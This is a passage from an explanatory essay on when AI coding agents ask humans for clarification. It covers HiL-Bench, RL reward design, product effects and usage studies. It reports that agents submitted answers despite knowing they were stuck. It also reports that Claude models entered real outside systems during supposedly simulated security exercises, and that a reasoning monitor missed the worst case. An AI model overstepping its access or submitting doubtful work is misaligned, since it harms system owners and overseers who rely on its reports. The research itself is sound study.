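An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so even fairly good recall led to a low success rate. If an agent finds each of four gaps 62% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 15% of attempts. At least one of three attempts then succeeds 38% of the time, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. The exact match is partly luck, because the same calculation predicts less than 1% for GPT-5.4-Pro, which solved 17%. Some tasks evidently had gaps that were much easier to notice.

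An agent could raise its recall by asking about everything, so the researchers score agents on Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The models in the table asked far fewer questions. The two GPT models averaged between one and two per task, and the highest average was Gemini's 6.6 on database tasks.

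*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 9 of 20 failures on database tasks (45%), Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In those runs it had no way to ask a human. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20, so the option made little difference, but the numbers are very small.

### Training a model to ask

The same team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and it solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its questions on the other, which suggests it learned something more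 general than a list of typical gaps. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

These rewards penalize useless questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. A question is then worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A model that fully followed this incentive could ask five useless questions for every useful one, and most users would want a higher penalty.

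### Newer models and stronger instructions

Models have improved a great deal on this test since the spring. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the same leaderboard, but its two results in the April paper average 25%, so Scale has probably changed how it runs the test. The best score has doubled even when compared with the 38.3% figure.

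At least some leading models, then, can tell when to ask. But Scale has made 200 of the 300 tasks public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Agents are also told that a knowledgeable colleague is available and instructed to ask about anything they can't resolve. The success rate doesn't measure how many needless questions an agent asked. Progress is also uneven, since Mistral Large 4, another recent addition, solved only 35.3%.

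The product around a model also affects how often it asks for help. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in May with several commercial and open coding agents. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% and Anthropic's Claude Code 3%, partly because some products discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. When the researchers added another tool for asking and much stronger instructions, Codex solved 53% but Claude Code only 15%.

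The two products responded to different wording. Codex asked nearly ten times as many questions when told it would fail if it didn't ask. That warning had little effect on Claude Code, which improved more when the researchers removed its permission to infer answers from existing code. These results involve older models than those now leading the leaderboard, but they show that a model's benchmark score need not carry over to a product built on it.

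Coding agents do not always ask more questions when a request is vaguer. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for managing servers and software, Claude Code running a Haiku model asked questions in 30% of runs when the user's intent was clearest. As the intent became vaguer, the rate rose to 34% and then 63%, before falling to 50%. A small Codex model asked three times as often in OpenAI's product as in the open-source OpenCode. The researchers suspect that a prominent tool for asking the user explains the difference.

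### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic studied 500,000 Claude Code sessions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer users a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%).

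Users would want an agent that can sense its own uncertainty to ask more on harder tasks. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the result. Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the sessions. A more basic problem is that a count of the questions an agent asked leaves out those it should have asked but didn't.

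Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

A question might have prevented many of those corrections, but the data do not show how many. Some users only discover what they want when they see a first attempt, and for a small change, looking at a draft may take less time than answering a question. Developers who publish their logs are also early adopters and may be unusually particular about their code.

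None of this shows whether the agents ask for help when the benefit justifies the interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared public material on five widely used coding agents and found none that documented a meaningful penalty for interrupting the user. Without such a penalty, a designer can't set the threshold from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, so the model's training and the product's default settings determine it instead.

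### A trigger without a forecast

The comparison with robots is weakest when it comes to what triggers a self-assessment. ET-GOA stores a forecast for every moment, so it can compute a surprise index by comparing the forecast with what happens. A coding agent usually runs a command without recording what it expects to see. Its language model can assign probabilities to the words of the output, but normal logs are full of unpredictable times and file names, so improbable output may not mean that anything important has changed. A designer could have the agent write down a checkable expectation before each command, such as "all twelve tests will pass", though this would cover only what the agent thought to predict.

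Another substitute is to have the model write several programs for the same request and ask the user when the programs behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method produces many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. Robot detectors that compare sampled movements can likewise raise too many false alarms.

Even a clear surprise may not make an agent reassess. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On another set, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that returned the whole solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. These figures probably overstate how often agents overlook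 the unexpected, because an agent might avoid a ready-made solution if using it looks like cheating.

*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes language-model agents that prepared the tip of a microscope used to image surfaces atom by atom. The agents noticed when the instrument behaved abnormally, but they attributed this to causes they had learned earlier and missed the real one. They needed human input mainly in these situations.

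A more serious case came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several Claude models had entered real outside systems during exercises they had been told were simulated. The models had considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, but they tended to discount it in favour of continuing the task. One model stopped after concluding that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the situation. Anthropic also found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A reassessment by the same model can therefore repeat the original mistake, and so can a monitor that relies on the model's explanation.

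### Gaps that cause no surprise

An agent may observe nothing unexpected when a detail is missing. If it decides that a "quick" pit stop is one under 25 seconds, the database returns a plausible number and no error. A locked folder, by contrast, produces an error at the first attempt to edit. This difference may be why agents in Chen and colleagues' study nearly always found the evidence they needed, while those in the HiL-Bench paper overlooked many gaps. A better measure of surprise would not help with the pit stops, because the result matches what the agent expects.

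Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose triggers based on checks made outside the model rather than on surprise or confidence. Before an agent uses a tool, software checks that the agent has every required input, can confirm the current state of the system and has the user's approval for that particular action. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason, so the missing fields trigger a question.

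The researchers tested seven models on 144 simulated requests. Of these, 120 lacked something necessary and 24 were complete and authorised. They compared these checks with a written instruction to pause when something was missing. The table shows two of the models.

| Model and condition | Incomplete or unauthorised requests stopped | Authorised requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no policy | 53% | 79% |
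| GPT-4o, written instruction | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, outside checks | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no policy | 62% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, written instruction | 76% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, outside checks | 90% | 79% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised requests, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models did not have this problem. The outside checks worked well for all seven models, but the researchers built the test around the same three conditions that the software checks. Someone must also specify the required inputs for every tool. The pit-stop question would still pass the checks, since a database accepts any valid query and has no field for what the user meant by "quick".

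### The cost of waiting

Stopping is usually much safer for a software agent than for a car. A coding agent that pauses leaves its files as they are, while a stopped car can block emergency vehicles. Programmers can also undo most edits, so a wrong guess does less harm and an agent needs less confidence before it acts. On Anthropic's public service for software developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This average includes a lot of ordinary programming, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that makes payments. An agent halfway through changing a live system may also be unable to pause safely.

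Waiting for an answer can also waste time. Suppose a user starts an eight-hour job in the evening, and the agent stops after five minutes to ask a question that takes ten seconds to answer. If the user doesn't see it until morning, almost the whole night is lost. If many agents depend on the same service and it fails, they may all send questions at once, as the robotaxis did in the power cut.

A software agent can often avoid this choice by asking its question and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In some of the problems in Chen and colleagues' test, the agent couldn't check its repair but could still make useful edits. The right response was to finish the repair, save it, and report that it was untested. A robot facing a blocked corridor seldom has as much useful work left to do.
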